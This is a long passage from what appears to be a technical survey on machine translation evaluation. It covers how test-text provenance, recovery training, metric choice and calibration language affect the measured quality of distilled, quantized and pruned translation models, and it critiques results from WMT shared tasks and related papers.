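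Wang, Tu and colleagues (2021) make a stronger case for content in *On the Language Coverage Bias for Neural Machine Translation*. They use "language coverage bias" to mean differences in subject matter between texts from different languages. They sorted the training pairs for several WMT tasks by likely original language and trained systems on each half. From Chinese to English, training on the source-original half gave 27.8 BLEU, compared with 20.6 for the target-original half and 27.5 for all the data.

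In a comparison of 500 translations, evaluators preferred the system trained on source-original data in 37% of cases and the one trained on target-original data in 21%. The second system's problems went beyond style, because it tended to leave out names and other important words. For example, it translated a sentence about the hairy crabs of Bacheng, a Chinese town, as "It is one of the city's most well-known image spokesmen."

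Wang and colleagues also found that the two halves differed almost six times as much in their content words (nouns, verbs and the like) as in their function words. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they had sorted the pairs with language models trained on news in each language. Such models are sensitive to topic, so the sorting itself produces some of the difference in content words. The differences in translation quality do not have this problem.

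The domain of the training text also had a large effect on Aji and Heafield's students. When they replaced the news in the round-trip data with film subtitles, the target-original score fell from 25.6 to 14.8 and the source-original score from 16.2 to 10.6. Domain does not explain the gap between the two halves of the test set, since both were news.

Ni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Original or Translated?*, avoided the sorting problem by using speeches from the European Parliament, whose records give the speaker's language. They varied the share of source-original pairs while keeping the amount of training data fixed. For German to English, a system trained only on target-original pairs scored 24.7 BLEU on source-original tests and 35.9 on target-original tests. A system trained only on source-original pairs scored 31.3 and 27.1, respectively. Which half of a test set scores higher therefore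 depends on the training data, and a distilled student's training data lean towards source-original. However, Ni and colleagues used only BLEU, so their scores may partly reflect how well the output matches the style of the references.

The remaining possible cause is noise, meaning errors in the machine-translated training text. Errors in a forward translation are more harmful than errors in a back-translation because the new system learns to reproduce them. Bogoychev and Sennrich tested this with Estonian, for which their systems were poor. When they made the forward translations with a system that was 2 BLEU points better, the final system's score rose by 3.2 points. With back-translation, a 6-point improvement raised it by 4.7. With such weak systems, forward translation also lost its usual advantage on source-original text. On the source-original half of the 2018 test set, the best system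 with back-translation scored 21.5 and the best with forward translation scored 20.8.

A student with a weak teacher might therefore lose quality on both halves. But noise does not seem to be the main reason for Aji and Heafield's result. Their round-trip data was machine-translated twice and could pick up errors each time, yet it produced a better student than real English did. A mixture of content, style and limited capacity fits the evidence best, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a distilled model.

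### How a translated reference can hide lost fluency

Equal BLEU scores on source-original text do not show that the student writes as well as the teacher. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, found, as Freitag's group had, that BLEU and human readers disagree on this kind of text. They compared systems trained only on human-translated pairs with systems that also used back-translation, in four translation directions. The results for English to German were typical:

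| Test text | Measure | Without back-translation | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-original | BLEU | 33.7 | 32.3 |
| Source-original | Human rating | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| Target-original | BLEU | 31.3 | 38.9 |
| Target-original | Human rating | −0.01 | 0.10 |

Professional translators rated each output against the source text, and their ratings are expressed in standard deviations from each rater's average. They preferred the system with back-translation on both halves in all four directions, whereas that system had the higher BLEU score on the source-original half in only one direction.

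Edunov and colleagues first asked whether translated input gave that system an unfair advantage. They had translators turn the German references back into English, which produced translated versions of the original English sentences. The content and the references stayed the same, so different news topics could not affect the comparison. BLEU rose by 6.0 points for the system without back-translation and by 6.9 for the other. Human ratings rose for both as well. Translated input really is easier, then, but by about the same amount for both systems. (The increase in BLEU may be too large, because the new input came directly from the reference and could follow its wording.)

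The references turned out to be a better explanation. Edunov and colleagues trained a language model on each system's German output and measured its perplexity on human-written text. On translated references, perplexity was nearly the same without back-translation (37.2) and with it (36.8). On original German, back-translation lowered perplexity from 82.2 to 57.4. Back-translation had brought the output much closer to natural German while barely changing how close it was to translated German, and BLEU against translated references does not measure that improvement.

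The reverse could happen when a student loses fluency. Aji and Heafield's teacher learned to produce real English news, while its students learned only from machine output. If the students' English became less natural, source-original BLEU might hardly change, while BLEU against original English would fall. The students' scores fit this pattern, although the other causes above would produce similar numbers.

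Bogoychev and Sennrich came closest to a direct test. They trained one French-to-English system normally, one with added back-translations and one with added forward translations. On text originally written in French, the system with forward translations had a higher BLEU score than the normal one on five of six test sets. Four native English speakers nevertheless gave it the lowest fluency score, 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the normal system and 4.05 for the one with back-translations. The systems did not differ significantly in how much of the meaning they conveyed.

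This makes it more likely that a distilled student's BLEU scores miss some loss of quality, but Bogoychev and Sennrich's experiment only loosely resembles distillation. Their three systems were all the same size, and they produced their forward translations by random sampling, which gives rougher text than the most probable translations that distillation normally uses. Their raters also agreed poorly with one another on fluency. Aji and Heafield did no human evaluation of their students and suggest it as future work.

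### Choosing a student for original web pages

Suppose a company wants a small model that translates Turkish web pages into English on a phone. Most of the pages were probably written in Turkish, so the source-original half of the test set is the better guide. In *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2019) add that the text people want translated usually also covers topics typical of the source language. They devised a score that divides the similarity of topics between texts from the two languages by the similarity within each language. It is 1 when the topics match completely and 0 when none do. German and English texts from WMT scored 0.79, and Chinese and English ones scored 0.65. Target-original text therefore represents the Turkish pages poorly in both topic and style.

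On that basis, the company should expect the 65 MB Tiny student to lose almost no BLEU and should ignore the pooled loss of 1.7. If it had set a maximum loss of one point, it would have rejected a suitable model because of the pooled figure. It should also prefer FT(Par+Mono) to FT(Par+BT) if those were the only choices.

Scores against the references may still overstate the student's quality. On source-original text, the student's type-token ratio is 0.158 and the teacher's is 0.164, while the references' is 0.151, so the student may gain some overlap just by using a less varied vocabulary. To find out, the company needs bilingual people to rate both models' translations of real pages, and English speakers to compare the same translations for fluency without seeing the source.

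For evaluators who cannot afford human raters, Edunov and colleagues recommend supplementing the evaluation by training one language model on natural text in the target language and comparing its perplexity on the two systems' outputs. For English to German, perplexity was 48.6 with back-translation and 52.6 without, consistent with the human preference for the system with back-translation.

Perplexity is a safe measure only alongside a check that the translation is complete, because a student model can lower it by dropping difficult words. Names like Bacheng, for example, are rare in English, so leaving them out lowers the perplexity. In Wang and colleagues' Chinese-to-English experiment, the system trained on target-original data had the lower perplexity, 25.9 against 31.0, even though it omitted more. When they replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with grammatical labels, the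 gap shrank to 13.4 against 14.2.

### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have directly replicated Aji and Heafield's comparison with a current teacher and student. De Gibert and colleagues found that most papers on distilled translation report BLEU, often as the only metric, and that the field has no standard evaluation. They also cite studies in which distillation made vocabulary and syntax less varied and rare words harder to translate. These effects are consistent with the lower type-token ratios, but they don't show how large the losses are on each kind of test text.

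*Investigating Model Compression for Neural Machine Translation in the Biomedical Domain* (2026) reports that its best distilled student came close to its teacher on EMEA, a test set of medical text. Such a result is more reassuring if the documents were originally written in the source language and someone has checked the student's fluency.

Testing one set of texts in both directions does not answer the question either, because the original language and the direction of translation change together. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) scores translation models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters on WMT24++, which consists of English texts and their translations into other languages. Translation out of English is therefore source-original and translation into English is target-original. For Arabic, Azerbaijani and Bulgarian, the smallest model trailed the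 largest by more when translating out of English than into it, on both metrics. This is the opposite of Aji and Heafield's pattern, but these models are not teacher and student, and a small model may write worse Arabic than English.

A replication would need to keep the translation direction fixed and use test text originally written in each language. WMT's regular test sets have not offered both since 2019, so a student like Aji and Heafield's would now be tested only on the kind of text where it lost almost nothing. The replication would also need to give the teacher and the student the same source text, or at least report the difference.

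## Recovery training that helped in one domain and hurt in another

Aji and Heafield's students learned to translate from a complete training set, and its source text largely determined where they did well. Engineers who quantize or prune a finished model often then train it for a much shorter time to restore some of the lost quality. The results of this recovery training, or healing, also depend on its source text. In *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (2026), Gowda describes a case where a few hundred steps of it improved a model's translations of one kind of text but made its translations of another much worse.

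### How recovery training works

Recovery training is ordinary fine-tuning. Engineers feed source sentences to the compressed model and adjust its weights so that the human translations become more probable. Some update every weight. *ESTS at WMT26*, for example, removes parts of a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model and then retrains everything that is left. Gowda used a cheaper method called QLoRA, which leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

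$$W' = \hat{W} + BA$$

Here $\hat{W}$ is the quantized matrix, $B$ is tall and thin, and $A$ is short and wide. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they have 131,072 entries, and only those change during training.

The correction applies to every input, but training measures errors only on the recovery text. If a change to $BA$ improves translation of news but worsens translation of social media posts, training does not measure the damage.

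### One model and two test sets

Gowda shrank Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, from 24.4 GB to 6.7 GB by quantizing it to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations and removing unneeded parts such as the image encoder. Neither step required calibration data. Gowda then trained the 4-bit model on Czech–German and English–Arabic text from GlobalVoices, a multilingual news site.

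The table gives scores on 600 GlobalVoices segments that Gowda kept out of the training data and on 1,121 segments from the 2025 WMT test set (WMT25). CometKiwi (higher is better) is related to COMET but needs no reference translation, while MetricX (lower is better) used references here.

| Training steps | GlobalVoices CometKiwi | GlobalVoices MetricX | WMT25 CometKiwi | WMT25 MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
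| 0 | 84.21 | 4.282 | 65.05 | 5.837 |
| 50 | 81.58 | 4.637 | 63.06 | 6.387 |
| 100 | 81.09 | 4.625 | 62.82 | 6.483 |
| 400 | 84.61 | 4.123 | 59.94 | 7.234 |

After 400 steps, a tester who had only the GlobalVoices set would conclude that recovery training had worked, because both metrics had improved. But MetricX error on the WMT25 set had risen by 24%, which a tester would report as serious damage. The 600 segments were held out of training, so the model had not seen the answers, but they came from the same site as the training text.

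The intermediate steps matter because engineers usually save several versions during training and keep the one that does best on held-out text. If the held-out text were GlobalVoices, they would keep the version from step 400, which is the worst of the four on WMT25. If they had stopped training at step 100, when scores were below the starting point on both sets, they would have avoided most of the damage. Between steps 100 and 400, MetricX error fell by 0.502 on GlobalVoices and rose by 0.751 on WMT25, so the model was apparently specializing during those steps.

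Recovery training is a poor choice for a company whose inputs mix the two kinds of text. It lowered MetricX error by 0.159 on GlobalVoices but raised it by 1.397 on the other kind, so it reduces average error only if more than 1.397 / (1.397 + 0.159), or about 90%, of the segments resemble GlobalVoices. With CometKiwi, the threshold is 93%.

The 4-bit model had also lost little quality to begin with. In Gowda's final results, its MetricX error on WMT25 was 5.570 without any recovery training, compared with 5.493 for the original model. The recovery experiment's higher starting figure of 5.837 probably dates from before Gowda fixed a fault in the software that ran the models, so it is not comparable with the final results. Gowda rejected the recovery-trained version.

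Recovery training can improve results on new text when compression has done more damage to the model. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a Gemma model from which the Vicomtech research centre had removed half of the feed-forward channels, a large part of the network. Fine-tuning on parallel text in several languages raised its CometKiwi score from 26.5 to 44.3 for Czech to German and from 48.9 to 58.3 for English to Arabic, on test text that was new to the team. The original model scored 56.3 and 61.5. The greater initial damage or the choice of training text may explain why training helped here.

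### Other differences between the two sets

GlobalVoices and WMT25 differ in more than domain. The WMT25 organizers deliberately selected difficult documents, and a model might lose more quality on difficult text whatever the subject.

The recovery training also left out English to Chinese, one of the three translation directions Gowda was preparing the model for. The 1,121 WMT25 segments apparently cover all three, so some of the damage may come from the direction left out of training. The WMT task also requires Egyptian Arabic, so if the GlobalVoices text is in standard written Arabic, the model may have learned the wrong variety. Separate scores for each direction would help test these explanations, but Gowda gives only combined scores.

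The result is still a provenance effect, because the same two versions of the model rank differently depending on where the test text came from. But it does not show how much of the loss comes from domain alone.

### Paired bootstrap testing

The difference between the original and the 4-bit model is small enough that it could depend on which segments happened to be in the test set. To check this, Gowda used paired bootstrap testing, which simulates many test sets from a single one:

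1. Translate all 1,121 segments with both models, score the translations, and subtract one model's score from the other's on each segment. Gowda arranged the signs so that a positive difference favors the original.
2. Draw 1,121 of these differences at random, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some segments come up several times, and about 37% do not come up at all.
3. Average the differences drawn, and note whether the average is positive.
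4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 4,000 averages.

The support for the original under metric $M$ is the share of positive averages:

$$S_M = \frac{1}{4000} \sum_{b=1}^{4000} \mathbf{1}\left[\bar{x}^{(b)} > 0\right]$$

Here $\bar{x}^{(b)}$ is the average in simulated test set $b$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the average is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tiny test set gave differences of +0.5, −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2. The average is 0.125, in favor of the original. One random draw might be +0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, which averages 0.025, so the original is still ahead. Another might be +0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, which averages −0.05, so the original is behind. If the original is often behind, its lead of 0.125 is weak evidence that it is better. Subtracting the scores before drawing makes the test paired and removes the effect of a segment being hard for both models.

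Gowda cautions that a support of 97% is not a 97% probability that people would notice a loss, and that a support near 50% does not prove the models equal. The test set may simply be too small. A rough estimate of the number of segments required is

$$N^* = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\bar{x}}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average difference and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2, for instance, it would take about 1,537 segments.

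The bootstrap draws every simulated test set from the same 1,121 WMT25 segments, so it shows only how much the result depends on chance within that kind of text. Gowda could not have used it to predict the GlobalVoices result, with any number of repetitions.

### Metrics that disagreed about the 4-bit loss

Gowda ran the test with several metrics. For each of three quantized versions, the table shows the percentage of simulated test sets in which the original model scored better. A value near 0 means that the quantized version scored better in almost all of them.

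| Metric | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-XXL, with references | 70.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MetricX-24-XXL, without references | 36.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ChrF, averaged over segments | 67.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 55.4 | 98.2 | 56.0 |
| COMET-22 | 60.9 | 58.7 | 89.0 |
| XCOMET-XL | 13.2 | 35.3 | 53.2 |
| BLEURT-20 | 12.6 | 60.2 | 39.8 |
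| CometKiwi-22 | 22.7 | 73.0 | 10.7 |
| Cometoid | 74.7 | 41.4 | 6.6 |

For the version with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, three metrics gave different results on the same translations. MetricX showed a clear loss, CometKiwi-XXL showed no reliable difference, and Cometoid showed a probable gain, with the 4-bit version ahead in about 93% of the simulated test sets.

High support under a single metric can also mislead. As a check, Gowda compared the original with a version that ran in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision, which should make almost no difference. The 32-bit version scored higher on BLEURT in 97.2% of the simulated test sets. Among dozens of comparisons, a few such results will occur by chance.

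To choose between the metrics, Gowda relied on WMT's 2024 comparison of automatic scores with professional human ratings. MetricX-24-XXL ranked in the top group, CometKiwi-XXL ranked above older metrics, and ChrF ranked much lower. This ranking is a sensible reason to trust MetricX more, but no people rated the Gemma translations, so it is unclear whether readers would notice the 4-bit loss.

In the recovery experiment, CometKiwi and MetricX scores both improved on GlobalVoices and both got worse on WMT25, so the conclusion depends on the text being translated. This is a separate problem from the one in the table above, where the conclusion depends on which metric scores the same translations. The agreement between the metrics also makes it less likely that the model merely learned to copy the style of the GlobalVoices references, because CometKiwi does not use them.

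FBK, an Italian research institute, used GPTQ and calibration data to quantize Gemma 3 12B to 8 bits for Czech-to-German translation. According to Gowda and colleagues, quantization improved the model's CometKiwi score from 56.26 to 56.97 but worsened its MetricX error from 6.31 to 6.91, with both metrics run without references. The organizers noticed the same pattern in other models that used calibration data, so the calibration text may have caused it, perhaps by moving the output towards a style that scores well on CometKiwi. These scores alone don't show a provenance effect, because that would require changing the calibration or test text while keeping the metric the same.

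A more extreme case is Vicomtech's version of Gemma with a quarter of the feed-forward channels removed. For English to Arabic, it scored 70.7 on CometKiwi, nine points above the uncompressed model, but its MetricX error was higher (5.63 against 5.36). In the other two translation directions, it was clearly worse than the original on both metrics. Gowda and colleagues warn that systems can game reference-free metrics.

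### The WMT compression tasks of 2025 and 2026

Gowda's model was an entry in WMT's model compression task. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gaido, Gowda and colleagues, 2025) describes the task's first year. Each edition had a constrained track, in which all participants compressed the same model, and an unconstrained track, in which they had more choice of model.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
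|---|---|---|
| Constrained track | Aya Expanse 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| Directions in that track | Czech→German, Japanese→Chinese, English→Arabic | Czech→German, English→Simplified Chinese, English→Egyptian Arabic |
| Unconstrained track | Any model, 15 directions | Any model under 20 billion parameters, same three directions |
| Participation | 3 teams, all constrained | 13 teams |
| Main quality scores | With references | Without references |

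The organizers ran all the models themselves and measured quality, size and speed. In 2025, simple quantization did best. One of the organizers' own 4-bit versions, made without calibration data, scored 55.5 on XCOMET for Czech to German, compared with 55.3 for the original, and took up 5.3 GB instead of 15 GB. AyaQ, a 4-bit entry made using GPTQ and calibrated on WMT data, scored only 40.3. Its makers did not submit a paper, so the cause is unknown, but calibrating on WMT data evidently did not guarantee a good score on a WMT test.

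One 2025 entry resembles Gowda's recovery experiment. Moslem, Al Farouq and Kelleher (2025) removed layers from Aya Expanse and report in *Iterative Layer Pruning for Efficient Translation Inference* that they maintained its translation quality. Their main entry kept 24 of the 32 layers and had recovery training on 100,000 sentences from News Commentary, a collection of news analysis. In the official evaluation it scored 39.9, more than 15 points below the original model. The narrow domain of the recovery training could explain part of the drop, but the organizers did not test the pruned model without that training, so their results do not show how much of the drop came from the training and how much from the pruning.

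Quantization did well again in 2026. The best 4-bit versions of Gemma took up 6.0 to 6.6 GiB instead of 22.7 and stayed within about one CometKiwi point of the original. Methods that replaced the weight matrices with much simpler ones mostly failed even after recovery training, scoring between 24 and 32 on Czech-to-German. In the unconstrained track, a 4-bit version of the newer Gemma 4 12B beat the uncompressed Gemma 3 in all three directions on both metrics.

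The 2026 findings include only reference-free scores because the organizers did not yet have the reference translations. They planned to add reference-based scores and ratings by a language model later, but neither appears to be public.

### What a blind test set protects against

Both competitions allowed constrained-track teams to calibrate and fine-tune their models on public WMT training data and on test sets from earlier years. WMT (2026) offered the 2025 test set as development data. A 2026 entry may therefore do well on WMT25 because its makers trained on that text or used it to choose their settings. Gowda used WMT25 to choose settings, such as how many weights should share a scaling factor.

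The organizers ranked the submissions on new WMT26 text, a blind test set for which participants did not have the correct answers. The blind test was especially important because Gowda was both an organizer and a participant. Gowda scored the models on WMT26 only after finalizing the submissions. The 4-bit model without recovery training had a MetricX error of 4.128, compared with 4.108 for the original, so the small loss on WMT25 did not result from tuning to that set.

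Gowda's alternative to recovery training also worked on the blind set. The 4-bit model produced four translations of each segment, and Cometoid, a small quality-estimation model, picked one. This reduced the MetricX error to 3.986, below the original model's. The method changes no weights, so it cannot damage other domains the way recovery training did, but it cut the speed from 5,131 to 1,456 tokens per second. Automatic scoring may also overstate the gain. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that automatic rankings may favor systems that choose among their outputs like this, and consider human ratings more reliable.

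Teams can still tune a model to a blind test set if they receive the source text before the models are due. WMT released the 2026 test data on June 18, and the models were due on July 15. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2025) openly used such a gap in WMT's general translation competition. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, translate the source sentences of the WMT25 test set, and trained Gemma 3 12B on the results. They had no access to the reference translations, but their training text matched the test domain perfectly. There is no sign that anyone did this in the compression task. If someone did, the blind test would measure performance on text the model had trained on, just as the held-out GlobalVoices segments measured performance on the site that supplied the recovery text.

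A company can avoid this bias by testing on its own documents and keeping them away from whoever compresses the model. If it also expects other kinds of input, it needs a second test set from a source that wasn't used in the recovery training.

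## Calibration language and test language in quantized and pruned models

Gowda's recovery training adjusted a compressed model over hundreds of steps. Calibration uses text much more lightly, usually without any training. The calibration text is nearly always English, even for multilingual models, and an English test could hide damage to the other languages. Some studies have found that the language of the calibration text matters, while others have found almost no effect.

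### How calibration text affects individual weights

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured in *AWQ* how much the calibration text contributes. They rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the channels (groups of weights that share an input) at full precision. Choosing the channels with the largest weights hardly helped (22.37), and choosing at random didn't help (24.23). Choosing those with the largest activations on the calibration text lowered perplexity to 11.39.

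Hardware handles mixed precision badly, so AWQ rounds every weight but first multiplies the important ones by some factor and divides their inputs by the same factor. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.14 rounds to 0.1, an error of 0.04. Doubled, it becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.3. Because the input is halved, this acts like a weight of 0.15, an error of 0.01. On average, doubling a weight halves its rounding error.

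Scaling up a weight to protect it can make the rounding coarser for its neighbours, because weights in the same group share one spacing, which depends on the largest of them. In OPT-6.7B, perplexity was 11.92 when the important 1% of weights were doubled, but 12.36 when they were multiplied by four. Extra precision for weights that matter in English may therefore reduce the precision of weights that matter in Bengali.

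GPTQ depends on the sample in a further way. After rounding weight $w_j$ to $\hat{w}_j$, it shifts each weight $w_k$ that it has not yet rounded, to make up for the error:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \frac{w_j - \hat{w}_j}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}\,[H^{-1}]_{jk}, \qquad H = 2XX^\top + \lambda I$$

Here $X$ again holds the activations on the calibration text, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If two inputs always rise and fall together in that text, adjusting the weight on one can cancel an error in the weight on the other. On text where only one of them is active, the errors no longer cancel, and the adjustment is itself an error. SparseGPT makes the same kind of correction after deleting weights, but Wanda and AWQ do not.

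### A mismatch test from 2023

Lin and colleagues suspected that GPTQ fitted its calibration text too closely. They quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, calibrating on either abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, or e-mails from the energy company Enron. They measured perplexity on other samples from both sources.

| Calibration text | Method | Tested on PubMed | Tested on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
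| PubMed | GPTQ | 32.48 | 50.41 |
| PubMed | AWQ | 32.56 | 45.07 |
| Enron | GPTQ | 34.81 | 45.52 |
| Enron | AWQ | 33.16 | 44.57 |

When the calibration text came from the other dataset, GPTQ's score worsened by 2.3 points on PubMed and 4.9 on Enron, while AWQ's worsened by only 0.5 to 0.6. An evaluator who calibrated and tested on PubMed would have found the two methods nearly equal, with GPTQ ahead by 0.08 points. With both methods calibrated on Enron, GPTQ was 1.65 points behind AWQ on the PubMed test.

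Both texts were English, the model is now several generations old, and the test came from the inventors of the winning method. But pairing every calibration text with every test text is a good design, and later researchers have applied it to languages.

### Perplexity in other languages

In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits with calibration text in several languages and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. The last column shows the results of calibrating on an equal mixture of ten languages.

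| Test language | AWQ, English | AWQ, matched | GPTQ, English | GPTQ, matched | GPTQ, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5.94 | 5.91 | 6.69 | 6.41 | 6.19 |
| Chinese | 9.99 | 9.89 | 12.24 | 11.23 | 10.79 |
| Swahili | 5.94 | 5.86 | 8.73 | 9.63 | 7.22 |
| isiXhosa | 66.54 | 64.25 | 89.28 | 79.85 | 77.44 |

Matching the calibration language to the test language lowered AWQ's perplexity by 0.4% to 3.4%. The effects were larger under GPTQ, and in one case matching was harmful, as Swahili perplexity was 10% higher with Swahili calibration than with English. Chimoto and colleagues point out that activations in the model's last layer were smaller on the Swahili sample than on most of the test text, so the sample may have missed extreme values. On another model, Qwen2.5 7B, switching from English to Swahili calibration lowered Swahili perplexity from 14.96 to 13.70, so the language itself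 is not the problem.

Calibrating on a related language can also help. Under GPTQ, isiXhosa calibration lowered Llama's perplexity on Zulu from 17.83 to 15.71, so a tester who chose Zulu as the "unseen" language would still get an overly favorable result.

Under GPTQ, the ten-language mixture beat matched calibration in every row. The comparison is slightly unfair because the single-language samples were machine translations of the English sample, while the mixture was ordinary web text. Chimoto and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural text in each language and report the same general pattern.

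But lower perplexity may not make the model more useful. AWQ's Swahili perplexities are all lower than the original model's 6.51, and rounding the weights probably didn't improve the model's Swahili. Chimoto and colleagues also tested the GPTQ models on three sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. They conclude that matched calibration beats English calibration there too, but their scores for individual languages don't support this. In the eight cases where the calibration and test languages were the same and weren't English, matched calibration did better than English calibration in two, worse in five and equally well in one. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Swahili calibration raised the Swahili score from 38.1 to 40.2, while Chinese calibration lowered the Chinese score from 39.2 to 35.3.

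### Bengali calibration for a translation model

Translation is a more practical test than perplexity. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) quantizes five models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and tests them on WMT24++, a set of English texts with translations into 55 languages and dialects. The paper covers translation both from and into English, 110 directions in all, and reports COMET scores for six of the languages.

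Marie and Fujita tested the effect of calibration language on Llama 3.1 8B, which does not officially support Bengali. They quantized the model with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, which saves models in the GGUF format. The program can use an importance matrix, a record of how strongly sample text activates the inputs to each weight, to round the more important weights more carefully. Marie and Fujita made one matrix from 10,000 tokens of English web text and another from 10,000 tokens of Bengali.

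| Version | Calibration | English→French | English→Bengali | French→English | Bengali→English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 77.7 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 72.4 |
| 4-bit | English | 77.2 | 75.1 | 81.6 | 63.9 |
| 4-bit | Bengali | 77.3 | 75.1 | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| 2-bit | English | 73.8 | 44.9 | 79.8 | 72.3 |
| 2-bit | Bengali | 73.5 | 48.0 | 80.2 | 71.5 |

At 2 bits, Bengali calibration raised the English-to-Bengali COMET score by 3.1 points, from 44.9 to 48.0, while the French scores barely changed. This is the paper's best evidence for matching the calibration language to the test language, but the gain recovered only a tenth of the 30.7 points the model had lost. Marie and Fujita warn that COMET can give high scores to output that is not a translation, so the gain may not have made the model any more usable.

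Marie and Fujita's text and table disagree on the results for Bengali to English. They write that Bengali calibration raised the score by 0.8 points at 2 bits, but the table shows a loss of 0.8. They also write that no 4-bit score changed by more than 0.2, but the table shows a gain of 1.9.

Stranger still, the 4-bit model translated Bengali into English much worse than the 2-bit model. This is probably not a misprint, because the same thing happened in the paper's experiment with decoding settings, where ChrF was 32.6 for the original model, 18.7 at 4 bits and 34.3 at 2 bits. Perhaps the 4-bit model often failed to answer in English.

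All the scores come from single runs, and Marie and Fujita caution that other software or hardware could change them. The choice of calibration sample seems to matter more than such rounding noise. In their main experiments, the same model calibrated on English Wikipedia text scored 46.2 at 2 bits for English to Bengali, 1.3 points better than with English web text. For Bengali to English, the two English samples gave 70.2 and 72.3 at 2 bits, and 68.0 and 63.9 at 4 bits. These gaps are wider than those between English and Bengali calibration in the table. The comparison is rough because the samples also differed in size, but the 3.1-point gain needs to be replicated with several samples in each language before anyone relies on it.

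### Large losses in one direction and small losses in the other

The 2-bit results for Qwen3 8B look like a strong provenance effect. These are the COMET points that the GGUF version lost, with English Wikipedia text for calibration:

| Language | Loss from English | Loss into English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Japanese | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Polish | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Bengali | 16.2 | 2.3 |
| Malayalam | 17.3 | 2.7 |
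| Zulu | 4.3 | 10.8 |

The middle column is entirely source-original and the right-hand column entirely target-original. For Bengali, the difference in differences is 13.9 points. This does not by itself show that translated Bengali is so simple that even a badly damaged model can handle it, though Marie and Fujita mention in a footnote that translated input may be easier.

But reversing the test simultaneously changed the direction of translation, the language the model had to write, and whether its input was a translation. Qwen3 was probably trained on much more English than Bengali, so compression may have damaged its Bengali writing while leaving its English intact. The same difference in COMET scores may also correspond to a larger difference in translation quality in one direction than in the other.

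The Zulu results are a reason to doubt the simple explanation. The Zulu input was also translated, yet the loss when translating into English was more than twice the loss when translating from English. Qwen3 does not officially support Zulu, and the original model scored only 42.0 when translating into it, so the score had less room to fall in that direction.

A test set of texts first written in Bengali, with professional English translations, would separate these causes. It would fill in the missing half of this table:

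| Direction | First written in English | First written in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| English→Bengali | 16.2 lost, natural input | Unknown, translated input |
| Bengali→English | 2.3 lost, translated input | Unknown, natural input |

Comparing the two cells in a row keeps the direction and output language fixed. If the 2-bit model also lost about two points on natural Bengali, translated input would not explain its good result, but if it lost ten, translated input would be a likely explanation. The new texts should match the old ones in domain and difficulty. Better still, a second translator could translate the English versions back into Bengali, much as Edunov's team did with German and English. This would give a natural and a translated Bengali input with the same content and English reference.

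### Four studies that found little benefit

Pruning shows most clearly how the choice of test changes the answer. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, removed half the weights of Llama 3 and Aya 23 models, using calibration text in seven languages. Perplexity was nearly always lower, sometimes much lower, when the calibration language matched the test language. When they pruned Llama 3 8B with SparseGPT, for instance, perplexity on Arabic was 34.4 after English calibration and 17.2 after Arabic calibration.

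On exams and question answering, calibrating in the test language gave the best score in only 26 of 50 comparisons, 18 of 25 with SparseGPT and 8 of 25 with Wanda. If the calibration language made no difference, this would still happen about four times in 25. On open-ended questions in German, Llama 3 8B scored 26.8 before pruning. After pruning with SparseGPT, it scored 10.5 with German calibration text and 9.7 with English. Kurz and colleagues suggest that calibration text helps preserve features specific to its language, while pruning destroys knowledge and reasoning that are not specific to any language.

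In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) used llama.cpp's importance matrices, as Marie and Fujita did, but on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. They reduced the model from 131 GB to between 38 GB (4-bit) and 23 GB (2-bit), using matrices computed from English, Norwegian and Malayalam text. They asked each version 2,000 multiple-choice and 2,000 free-form questions in English and in Norwegian. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant differences between calibration languages.

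That does not rule out a small benefit. If a model answers 80% of 2,000 questions correctly, sampling error alone is about 1.8 points either way. GPT-4o had translated the Norwegian calibration text from English, and the Norwegian questions were also translations, so the study contained none of the natural Norwegian that a user would type. The models answered the multiple-choice questions with a single token, so the test did not measure how well they write. Borgersen and Goodwin acknowledge that native speakers might notice differences in naturalness, as human raters did in earlier work on quantized models.

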